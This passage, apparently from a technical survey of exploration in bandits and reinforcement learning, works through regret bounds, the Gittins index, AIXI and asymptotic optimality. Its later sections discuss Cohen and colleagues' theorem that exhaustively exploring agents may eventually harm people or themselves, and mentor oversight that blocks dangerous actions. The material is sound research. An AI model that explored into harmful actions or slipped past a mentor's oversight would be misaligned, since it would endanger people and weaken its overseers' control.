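The agent commits to the worse arm if this difference comes out below zero, which is about 2.1 standard deviations under its mean. This happens in about 2 per cent of runs, by the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which involves no approximation, gives an upper limit of $e^{-m\Delta^2} = e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent. This limit is loose here, but proofs use it because it holds for every pair of arms with the same gap and rewards between 0 and 1.

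The agent loses 50 × 0.2 = 10 units of reward during exploration. After that, it loses an average of about 0.0037 per round, so its expected regret is about 47 after 10,000 rounds and about 3,700 after a million. A larger $m$ reduces the average loss per round but never to zero, because there is a probability of $0.15^m$ that the better arm gives no reward in any of its $m$ samples while the worse arm gives a reward in all of its samples. Regret is therefore linear for every fixed $m$.

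Committing also removes a safeguard. A greedy agent's overestimates correct themselves, but an agent that has committed ignores all later results.

### Fitting the exploration phase to the number of rounds

Linear regret is not inevitable if the agent knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance and explores for longer when $T$ is larger. With two arms, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$R_T \;\leq\; m\Delta + T\Delta\, e^{-m\Delta^2}.$$

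The first term is the reward lost by exploring, and the second is the reward lost by committing to the wrong arm. Exercise solutions from the University of Mannheim derive the $m$ that minimises a bound of this form for a wider class of rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives $m = \ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, rounded up.

In the example, this means sampling each arm 150 times for a run of 10,000 rounds and 265 times for a run of a million. The bound on regret is then about 35 for the shorter run and 58 for the longer one. A hundred times as many rounds adds only 23 units to the bound, because the chance of a wrong commitment is now at most $1/(T\Delta^2)$. A wrong commitment adds at most $T\Delta$ to the regret, so its expected contribution is at most $1/\Delta$, or 5 units, however long the run is.

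This agent's exploration phase has to be tuned to both $T$ and the gap. If it is tuned for 10,000 rounds and the agent keeps running after that, regret is linear again. If $T$ is known but the gap is not, the exploration phase has to allow for gaps that are hard to detect. Foster and Rakhlin give a regret bound of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for explore-then-commit with $A$ arms and a suitable exploration phase. They prove the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for an agent that chooses at random in a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, with $\varepsilon$ of order $(A/T)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that share is 6 per cent for two arms and 10,000 rounds, and just over 1 per cent for two arms and a million rounds.

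An agent can also use the data to choose when to commit, for example by alternating between the arms until the difference between them is clear. This avoids the $T^{2/3}$ rate, but *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) proves that regret is still twice what the best agents achieve. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the best possible regret is about $2\ln T/\Delta$ when the agent doesn't know the gap $\Delta$. The limit for explore-then-commit is $4\ln T/\Delta$, or $\ln T/\Delta$ if the agent knows the gap, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) also derives. The loss arises because the agent can't reverse its choice when the arm it chose starts to perform poorly. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) removes this loss with a four-stage version in which the first commitment is provisional.

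### The least exploration that works

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved how much exploration an agent needs if it is to do well on every instance. "Doing well" here means that, for any set of means, regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$. This excludes agents such as "always pull the first arm". For every agent that qualifies, and every suboptimal arm $a$,

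$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[n_T(a)]}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{I(\mu(a), \mu^*)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the relative entropy between the two arms' reward distributions. When rewards are 0 or 1, it is

$$I(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and it measures how quickly samples from an arm with mean $p$ rule out the possibility that its mean is $q$. In the example, $I(0.5, 0.7)$ is about 0.087. The agent must therefore try the worse arm about $11.5 \ln T$ times, which is some 106 trials in 10,000 rounds, at a cost of 21 units of reward. For a million rounds, the figures are 158 trials and 32 units.

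The proof compares the true world with one in which the second arm's mean is slightly above 0.7, so that the second arm is now the best. The first arm's rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so only pulls of the second arm can distinguish them. After $n$ such pulls, the results are typically about $e^{nI}$ times as probable in the true world as in the alternative. Suppose that the agent usually pulls the second arm only $n = (1-\delta)\ln T/I$ times, for some small $\delta > 0$. In the alternative world, the same results would lead it to do the same thing with a probability of roughly

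$$e^{-nI} = T^{-(1-\delta)}.$$

The agent would then miss the best arm in almost all $T$ rounds, so the expected number of misses would be about $T \times T^{-(1-\delta)} = T^{\delta}$. This is a positive power of $T$, which contradicts the assumption about the agent's regret.

Typical results from 50 pulls are about 78 times less probable under the alternative. Typical results from 106 pulls are about 10,000 times less probable, which is the strength of evidence needed to justify a decision that could be wrong for 10,000 rounds. The theorem concerns the limit of very large $T$, so 106 is a guide to how much exploration is needed, not a strict minimum for a run of that length. Lai and Robbins also constructed agents that attain the bound by using upper confidence bounds on the arms' means.

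No fixed number of trials satisfies the bound forever, because $\ln T$ grows without limit. But the bound grows slowly. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 adds only about 53 required trials of the worse arm.

### Exploration that becomes rare but never ends

An agent that doesn't know how long it will run can explore less and less often without ever stopping. Robbins proposed such a rule in 1952. As Lai and Robbins describe it, the designer chooses two increasingly sparse lists of rounds in advance, one for each arm. The agent pulls each arm in the rounds on its list, and in all other rounds it pulls the arm with the higher average. For example, the first arm's list could be rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the second arm's list could be the round after each of these. Because the agent never stops sampling either arm, both averages converge to the true means, and from some round on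 the better arm always has the higher average. The forced pulls of the worse arm reduce the total reward by only about 20 units in 10,000 rounds. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), the rule became a prototype for a class of methods in control engineering.

Exploration can also be random, with a probability that falls over time. How fast it falls then decides whether the agent can lock in. Take the unlucky start from the greedy example, where the better arm's first sample is 0 and the worse arm's is 1, and suppose that from round 3 the agent pulls the arm that looks worse with probability $1/t$. The probability that it has not retried the better arm by round $t$ is

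$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{2}{t},$$

which approaches zero. If the agent explores with probability $1/t^2$ instead, the corresponding product approaches 2/3. Two thirds of the agents with this start never try the better arm again, and since the start has probability 0.15, at least a tenth of all runs end in lock-in.

The difference follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemmas. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. The sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is about 1.64, so exploration at this rate eventually stops. If the sum is infinite, as it is for $1/t$, and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen. An agent's choices depend on earlier results, so they are not independent, but an extended version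 of the lemma gives the same conclusion as long as the probabilities given the past have an infinite sum.

In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) used this extension to define the now-standard condition, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). An agent satisfies it if it tries every action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring, and its probability of choosing the action with the highest estimate approaches 1. Exploring at random with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a situation, with $c$ between 0 and 1, meets both requirements.

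A form of Boltzmann exploration does too. It chooses each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{estimate}}$, where $\beta$ rises over time. If two estimates differ by 0.2 and $\beta = \ln t/0.2$, the arm with the lower estimate has a probability of $1/(t+1)$. Doubling $\beta$ changes this to $1/(t^2+1)$, and exploration eventually stops. A designer who tunes such a schedule by its early performance could easily choose one that stops exploring, since both versions soon look almost greedy.

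An agent that explores infinitely often is guaranteed to find the best arm, but not quickly. If it explores at a rate of $1/t$, it deliberately tries the apparently worse arm only about $\ln T$ times, or roughly nine times in 10,000 rounds. The Lai and Robbins theorem requires $11.5 \ln T$ tries in the example, so the agent's regret can't stay below every positive power of $T$ on all pairs of arms.

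A designer may prefer exploration at a constant rate, even though it makes regret linear, because arms can change. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent adapts more slowly as its exploration fades, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never settles fully on the best actions. In tasks with many steps, constant exploration can even change which action is best. In their small example, an agent that explores half of the time should avoid an otherwise better route because it would sometimes take a low-reward action there by accident. Their proofs also assume that every situation can be reached from every other, which rules out traps. The proofs' conditions are sufficient for success but not always necessary in practice. Singh and colleagues note that greedy learning had produced the best backgammon program of its day and strong systems for controlling elevators.

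### Finding the best arm alone or in a group

When several agents share their results, each can explore less. In *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010) asked whether strategies that find the best arm when an agent learns alone also find it in a network where agents see their neighbours' pulls and rewards. They count a strategy as successful if its probability of choosing a best arm approaches 1, however long this takes.

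| Strategy | How it explores | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing epsilon-greedy | Pulls arms that look worse with a falling probability | Succeeds if the probability falls slowly enough | Some versions that succeed alone fail in a group of copies |
| Simulated annealing | Switches from its current arm to worse-looking arms less and less often | Succeeds with a suitable schedule | Some versions that succeed alone fail in a group of copies |
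| Greedy with a favourite | Mostly pulls the best-looking arm, but also returns to a favourite arm | Succeeds or fails, depending on the schedule | Some groups succeed though every member would fail alone, and others do the reverse |
| Payoff-proportional choice | Pulls each arm in proportion to the total reward seen from it | Succeeds | Succeeds among its own kind, but can fail beside stubborn neighbours |

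The results for payoff-proportional choice assume that all rewards lie between two positive constants, which excludes the running example.

A group can fail to find the best arm even when each member would find it alone. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues construct an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ when it is alone and $1/t^2$ when it has a partner. Alone, it finds the best arm because the sum of $1/t$ over time is infinite. In a pair, both agents may see only failures from the best arm at first, and because the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, there is then a positive probability that neither ever tries it again. This example relies on a steep drop in exploration. If each partner only halved its rate to $1/(2t)$, the sum would still be infinite and the pair would succeed.

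Groups can also succeed where every member would fail alone. Suppose each doctor in a network has a favourite treatment, prescribes it with probability $1/t$ when another looks better, and otherwise prescribes whatever looks best. A doctor working alone starts with the favourite and never tries anything else, because the untried treatments have initial estimates of 0 and the favourite's average can never fall below 0. But if every treatment is some doctor's favourite, some doctor will test the best one. That doctor's neighbours learn how good it is and adopt it, and then their neighbours do the same.

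The payoff-proportional agent is vulnerable for another reason. It adds up rewards instead of averaging them, so an arm gains weight simply because many neighbours pull it. In Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' construction, if rewards lie between 1 and 2, seven neighbours who always pull the same suboptimal arm are enough to make the agent choose that arm more than half the time in the long run.

### Problems in which exploration should never stop

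The results so far assume that a best arm exists. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a problem in which there is always a better arm. A student guesses the opening digits of $\pi$, and a teacher pays for a correct sequence and charges for a wrong one, with larger sums for longer sequences. The student can collect a safe payment by repeating the digits already known, or risk a charge by guessing the next one.

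In the formal version, the agent guesses the start of a secret endless sequence of positive integers. With one choice of parameters, a correct guess of length $k$ pays $2^k$, a wrong one costs $2^{k-1}$, and each attempt at the next number succeeds with probability 1/4. Suppose that the agent knows the first $k$ numbers and discounts the future by $\gamma = 0.9$ per round. If it stops exploring, it earns $2^k$ in every round, which is worth $10 \times 2^k$ in total. If it tries the next number once and then exploits what it knows for ever, the expected value is

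$$2^k\left[\tfrac14\,(2 + 18) + \tfrac34\,(-1 + 9)\right] = 11 \times 2^k.$$

One more attempt is therefore worth making at this and every later stage, because both sides of the comparison scale with $2^k$. Whenever an agent stops exploring, it gives up an available improvement. But exploring in every round is no better, since each attempt loses $0.25 \times 2^k$ on average and only exploitation can recover the loss.

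Arumugam and colleagues prove that, in the general version, neither an agent that stops exploring nor one that always explores is optimal. They also show that, for any finite number of rounds, some policy that randomly mixes the two is at least as good as every other policy. They conjecture that the best probability of exploring does not fall towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With the parameters above, it would approach one half.

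The argument depends on rewards having no upper limit. With bounded rewards, there is always an optimal policy that eventually stops exploring, so a planner may choose to stop. Unbounded rewards alone are not enough. If each new number added 1 to the payment instead of doubling it, and a wrong guess still made the agent lose as much as a round's safe payment, the possible gain from another guess would eventually be too small to justify the risk.

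Arumugam and colleagues suggest that language models may face the unbounded version, since a better response to a prompt might always exist and a cap on reward would imply a known limit on human satisfaction. This may describe what users want, but not training in which a checker marks answers 0 or 1. In that training, a correct answer already earns the maximum, so the model can't gain more reward by looking for a better one.

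## Proofs about agents that plan for long-run reward

In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild proved that an agent can plan for long-run reward, value information correctly and still settle on the worse arm for good. As Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, he showed that the best possible plan for a discounted bandit problem need not pull the best arm infinitely often, and that with positive probability the planner never identifies that arm. Rothschild called this *incomplete learning*. McLennan (1984) and Brezzi and Lai (2000, 2002) later studied it too.

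### The Gittins index and a worked case

An optimal plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of results, which makes it hard to compute. Gittins and Jones found a shortcut in 1974 for problems in which pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. The planner gives each arm a number, now called the *Gittins index*, that depends only on that arm's results. It then always pulls the arm with the highest index.

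The index is a guaranteed payment per round. It is the payment at which the planner would be indifferent between taking it forever and pulling the arm at least once more, with the right to switch to the payment later. With discount factor $\gamma$,

$$G = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling the arm, which may depend on the results. If the planner already knows an arm's mean, the index equals the mean. For an uncertain arm the index is higher than the expected reward, because the planner can walk away from bad results and keep the good ones.

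Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, that one arm has a known mean reward of 0.6, and that the other gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown mean. The planner starts with a uniform prior over that mean, from 0 to 1.

| Results from the unknown arm | Expected reward | Gittins index | Choice against 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.703 | Try it |
| One failure | 0.333 | 0.500 | Drop it |
| One success | 0.667 | 0.800 | Continue |
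| One success, one failure | 0.500 | 0.635 | Continue |
| One success, two failures | 0.400 | 0.516 | Drop it |

The planner tries the unknown arm although its expected reward is lower, and drops it after a single failure. It never returns, because an arm's index changes only when the planner pulls that arm, and the known arm's index is constant.

Simple arithmetic confirms both choices. Always pulling the known arm is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. Now consider a plan that tries the unknown arm once, stays with it forever after a success, and goes back to the known arm after a failure. All the rounds after the first have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so this plan is worth

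$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 9 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times 9 \times 0.6 = 6.2.$$

After a failure, another pull has an expected reward of 1/3, which is 0.27 less than the known arm gives. The chance that the unknown arm is better is 16 per cent, and in those cases it is better by 0.13 on average. Even if one more pull revealed the arm's true mean, the information would be worth only 9 × 0.16 × 0.13, or about 0.19.

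If the unknown arm's true mean is 0.7, its first pull fails 30 per cent of the time, and the planner then loses 0.1 per round forever. A success followed by two failures has the same effect and happens another 6 per cent of the time. Longer unlucky sequences raise the probability further. Regret is therefore linear, as it is for a greedy agent that settles permanently on the worse arm, even though this planner chose the best plan available.

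### Whether stopping early is a failure

Settling on a worse arm is clearly a failure by the standard of regret. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, point out that the optimal plan under discounting always has infinite expected regret in the long run when the arms are independent. But they draw the opposite conclusion from most of the bandit literature. A decision-maker who discounts the future wants the largest discounted sum of rewards, and settling on a worse arm can be part of the best way to get it. In their simulations, methods with excellent long-run guarantees could earn less discounted reward than methods that weigh the reward lost by exploring against the benefit.

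The worked case partly supports them. A planner that gives up after one failure is right to do so in 84 per cent of cases, according to its own prior. An agent that always tried again would, on average, lose more than it gained. But this defence depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, rewards more than ten rounds ahead make up only about a third of the total weight. If the designers run the system for a million rounds and value every round equally, they have given the planner the wrong objective, and it will stop exploring too early for their purposes however well it plans.

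A more patient planner is less likely to settle on a worse arm. At a discount factor of 0.99, the unknown arm's index is about 0.70 after one failure, so the planner tries it again. After two failures the index is about 0.57 and the planner gives up. An arm with a mean of 0.7 starts with two failures 9 per cent of the time. The probability of settling on a worse arm is positive for every discount factor below 1, but Francetich and Kreps show that the loss disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. Their argument uses a schedule like Robbins's, which explores increasingly rarely and whose average reward approaches the highest possible. An optimal planner does at least as well as this schedule at every discount factor, so its value approaches the same maximum. The result assumes that the planner's prior gives the truth positive probability.

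Even an optimal planner may never test an action that could be better if it discounts future rewards too heavily. In another of Francetich and Kreps's examples, a firm has a reliable tool that earns 4 a day after costs. A speculative tool would earn an average of 8.1 a day if good days for it are common, and 0.9 if they are rare. The firm is 99 per cent sure that they are rare. It can test the speculative tool by carrying both, which lowers its expected earnings by about 0.46 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a test that settled the question in one day would be worth only 0.37, so an optimal planner never runs it. With a discount factor of 0.99, such a test would be worth about 4, which is enough to cover a few days of testing.

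A planner that looks only one day ahead never tests the tool, however much it values future reward. One good day would lower its confidence that good days are rare from 99 to about 92 per cent, which is not enough to change its choice, so it assigns the test no value. Two good days in a row would change its choice.

### Incomplete learning without a rejected arm

In the examples so far, the agent stops learning because it rejects an option. Keskin and Zeevi describe a more gradual process, in which the agent's choices drift towards an action that produces no information. They use Rothschild's term for this process, but their theorem does not concern planners, because their agent is myopic, like a greedy agent.

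The agent sets a control $x_t$, such as a dose, and observes $y_t = \theta x_t + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is an unknown sensitivity. In each round it estimates $\theta$ by least squares and chooses the control that would be best if the estimate were exact. In Keskin and Zeevi's example, that control is the estimate minus 1. If the estimate reaches 1, the agent sets $x_t = 0$ and observes only noise, so the estimate stays at 1. When the estimate is near 1, the controls are small and the data contain little information about $\theta$, so the agent has difficulty correcting the estimate. With a true sensitivity of 2.5, the estimate converged to 1 in about 20 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs.

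They prove that this happens with positive probability for a whole family of such rules. If the range of possible sensitivities excludes the value at which the control becomes uninformative, the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. A sensitivity that changes over time within fixed limits does not prevent incomplete learning, but restricting the agent's memory to a suitably chosen window of recent data does, without any forced exploration.

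### AIXI and asymptotic optimality

Bandit planners are uncertain about only a few things, whereas AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, considers all computable environments, meaning every way a computer program could turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards. It gives environments with shorter programs more prior weight, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of what an ideal learner could do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting.

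In such general environments, an agent's early choices can affect everything that follows, so theorists compare it with the best that anyone could do from its current position. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the expected discounted reward from round $t$ on for an agent with policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, after the history $h_{<t}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a given class,

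$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

An agent is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all rounds so far approaches 0. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of rounds they take up approaches 0. In a two-armed bandit, the strong version requires the probability of pulling the better arm to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that the share of rounds spent on that arm approaches 1. The planner in the worked case meets neither standard when the unknown arm is better.

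Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can have this property. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this surprising because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

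*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how such an agent stops. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown round $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never pays, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each starting round $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Its discount factor is 0.9.

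In round 0, the risky action pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once and keeping to it only if it pays is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, against 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent explores. Now suppose that it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the risky action will ever pay is then 1/103, and any plan that includes another attempt is worth, from the round of that attempt on, at most

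$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent plays safe from then on. By the same calculation, a failure in round 9 or later ends its exploration. If the risky action starts to pay in round 150, the agent will keep collecting 0.5 per round when it could get 1.

### What eventual optimality requires

The opposite policy, exploring enough to rule out every such possibility, is very demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

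The proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, whenever the agent plays three downs in a row, its value at the start of the run is at most $0.9^3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36$, instead of 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some round it never does it again. A second environment is identical except that, after that round, three downs in a row make every later down give a reward of 1. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, because it no longer plays three downs in a row. Its value therefore remains at most 0.5, while always playing down would have a value of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$.

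This argument need not apply to an agent that randomises, because the probability that it starts a run that loses reward can approach 0 while such runs still happen infinitely often. For example, if it plays down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ in round $t$, the chance of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, and these chances sum to infinity. Cohen and colleagues report that a randomising agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

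The weak standard is easier to meet, but whether any agent can meet it depends on how the agent discounts future reward. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets it in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. In round $t$, the agent starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/t$, and the burst lasts about $\log t$ rounds. The bursts have to get longer because a single experimental action would never reveal a reward that takes a sequence of actions to unlock. No agent can meet the weak standard if its planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. It would have to explore for periods as long as its whole life so far, so its average loss of reward would not shrink to zero.

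No deterministic agent that a computer could run meets the weak standard either. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent's program prescribes and 1 for any other, so the agent always gets 0. Lattimore and Hutter do not think this should worry engineers much, since the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and designed to defeat it.

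Thompson sampling avoids incomplete learning by acting on hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, does what would be best in that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the worked case, after one failure, it would retry the unknown arm with probability 0.16, the chance that the arm is better. This probability changes with further results but never reaches 0, so the agent never rules the arm out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents a proof, developed with co-authors, that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general stochastic environments, meaning that the expected gap to the optimal value approaches 0. Its regret is also sublinear if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets suitable conditions.

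### Priors that discourage exploration

How much a planner explores depends on its prior, and Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how far a prior can suppress exploration. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. The language has only a limited effect on sequence prediction, because the data soon correct for the choice. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it collects data only about the actions it takes.

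Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary computable policy, which could be "do nothing", and construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow it. Under this prior, the agent puts most of its belief in an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small number. The prior gives this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. As long as the agent obeys, both predict exactly the same observations, so the evidence never favours one over the other, and the agent's belief in the punishing environment remains $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation is then worth at most

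$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.01, where the highest possible value is 1. The punishing environment correctly predicts everything AIXI sees and is wrong only about actions AIXI avoids. AIXI would make the same mistake with any amount of data collected under the policy, so bad luck in its samples is not the cause.

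The theorem shows that such priors exist, even among priors that include every computable environment. It rules out a guarantee for AIXI that holds whatever the programming language. It does not show that a prior anyone would choose in good faith has this effect, and the construction has to build in the policy the agent will follow. Leike and Hutter mention adding a separate exploration component as one way to alleviate the problem.

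### Traps

So far, a planner that stops exploring has looked worse than an agent that never stops. The comparison changes in environments with traps, where some mistakes can't be undone.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. One door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the other to 0. If the agent doesn't know which is which, then for at least one arrangement of the doors, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrong. No agent can therefore guarantee sublinear regret here. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position. Every policy earns 0 behind the wrong door, so an agent trapped there counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this consequence and consider it hard to avoid.

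Cohen and colleagues show that even this weak requirement is dangerous. Their theorem applies to any event that could happen to the agent or be caused by it. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed, computable routine for $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or stop being accessible in this sense. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left in a state where its destruction is no longer accessible, which they call being incapacitated.

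The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must "try everything". Suppose the agent carries out some routine seven times and never again, although the situation for it keeps coming up. Consider an environment identical to the true one, except that the eighth attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out. There, it would miss a large improvement each time it declined to try again. An agent with a guarantee for all computable environments must therefore make an eighth attempt, and by the same argument a ninth. If every attempt carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of surviving $n$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a risk of one in a thousand, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

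The argument needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum. An agent already sure of nearly perfect rewards has nothing to gain from trying anything else. But Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything even without this assumption. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, except that the dangerous opportunity has to come up in a lasting share of rounds, not just infinitely often.

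How alarming this is depends partly on the meaning of "incapacitated". The term covers any agent that no longer has recurring opportunities to destroy itself, including one that has somehow made its surroundings safe. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of self-destruction without losing a great deal of ability, since even a pen gives a person such a means. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the destruction it predicts could come after any period designers care about.

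The theorem covers every event, so it applies to more than the agent's own survival. The event could be serious harm to people that has no effect on the agent's reward. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause that harm, it will eventually do so by trying options it has not ruled out, even though it has no preference for causing harm.

One commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post in which Cohen introduced the paper, argued that an agent needs such exhaustive exploration only if it has to do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter added that people know this won't happen and can do well without testing for it. Cohen agreed that nobody seriously expects such a change, but answered that more realistic uncertainty leaves the same choice between giving up some knowledge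 and risking destruction. The objection does limit the theorem, since an agent that reliably knows which experiments are pointless can skip them, but such an agent also gives up the guarantee that the theorem is about.

This makes AIXI's habit of giving up on exploration less of a defect. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. But a Bayesian planner that stops exploring is not necessarily safe, because how much it explores before then depends on its prior. If the prior understates a danger, the planner could enter a trap while following its best plan.

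### Mentors and asking for help

Cohen concludes in the forum post that agents shouldn't explore by themselves and that a person or some other trusted party should do it for them. Someone who already knows the dangers can steer the agent towards situations where it has less to lose by learning. When asked why designers shouldn't just build Bayes-optimal agents instead, Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal isn't much help in predicting whether it will balance learning and safety well.

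The paper turns this into an agent called Mentee. It exploits by choosing the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under its beliefs, and explores by letting a mentor choose the action. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's policy. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so, measured by how far its beliefs would shift. Because the priors leave it only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit if its planning horizon stays bounded. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

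This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor in the running example always pulls the 0.5 arm, Mentee is guaranteed to match only 0.5, although it may do better. Vanessa Kosoy proved a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In her setting, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the mentor always has some positive probability of choosing the best action. Her agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, and its regret stays finite however long it runs. Cohen and colleagues could not adopt this restriction for general environments, because it would be of little use where no situation occurs twice.

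Other methods let the agent decide when to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues list several triggers from earlier work: a high probability that the reward will fall below some threshold, a situation unlike any the agent has met, or one in which the best and worst available actions look almost equally good. Each trigger depends on the agent's own estimates, so an agent that is confidently wrong about a danger may never ask. (Asking a person which outcomes are desirable raises a separate problem, because the answers themselves may have a price.)

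A mentor can also watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this solution when the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but they doubt that mentors always can. For example, a pilot may never have flown some fatal combination of manoeuvres because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise it as fatal when an autopilot begins it. An agent that explores only by handing control to the mentor avoids that danger while exploring, even though neither has identified it.

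## Proofs about learners that strengthen rewarded actions

Some learners keep a probability of choosing each arm and raise it when that arm yields a reward, without estimating the arms' rewards or planning ahead. Engineers call them *learning automata*, and the simplest follows the *linear reward-inaction rule*. Norman introduced this rule in mathematical psychology, and Shapiro and Narendra arrived at it independently in engineering.

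Let $p$ be the probability of pulling the better arm and $\gamma$ a step size between 0 and 1. When the better arm gives a reward, the learner raises $p$ by $\gamma(1-p)$. When the worse arm gives a reward, it lowers $p$ by $\gamma p$. After a round without a reward, it leaves $p$ unchanged, hence the "inaction" in the name. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) use the rule to divide a fund between two traders. Each day the investors pick one trader at random, with probability equal to his share of the fund, and check how he did. If he did well, they give him part of the other trader's share.

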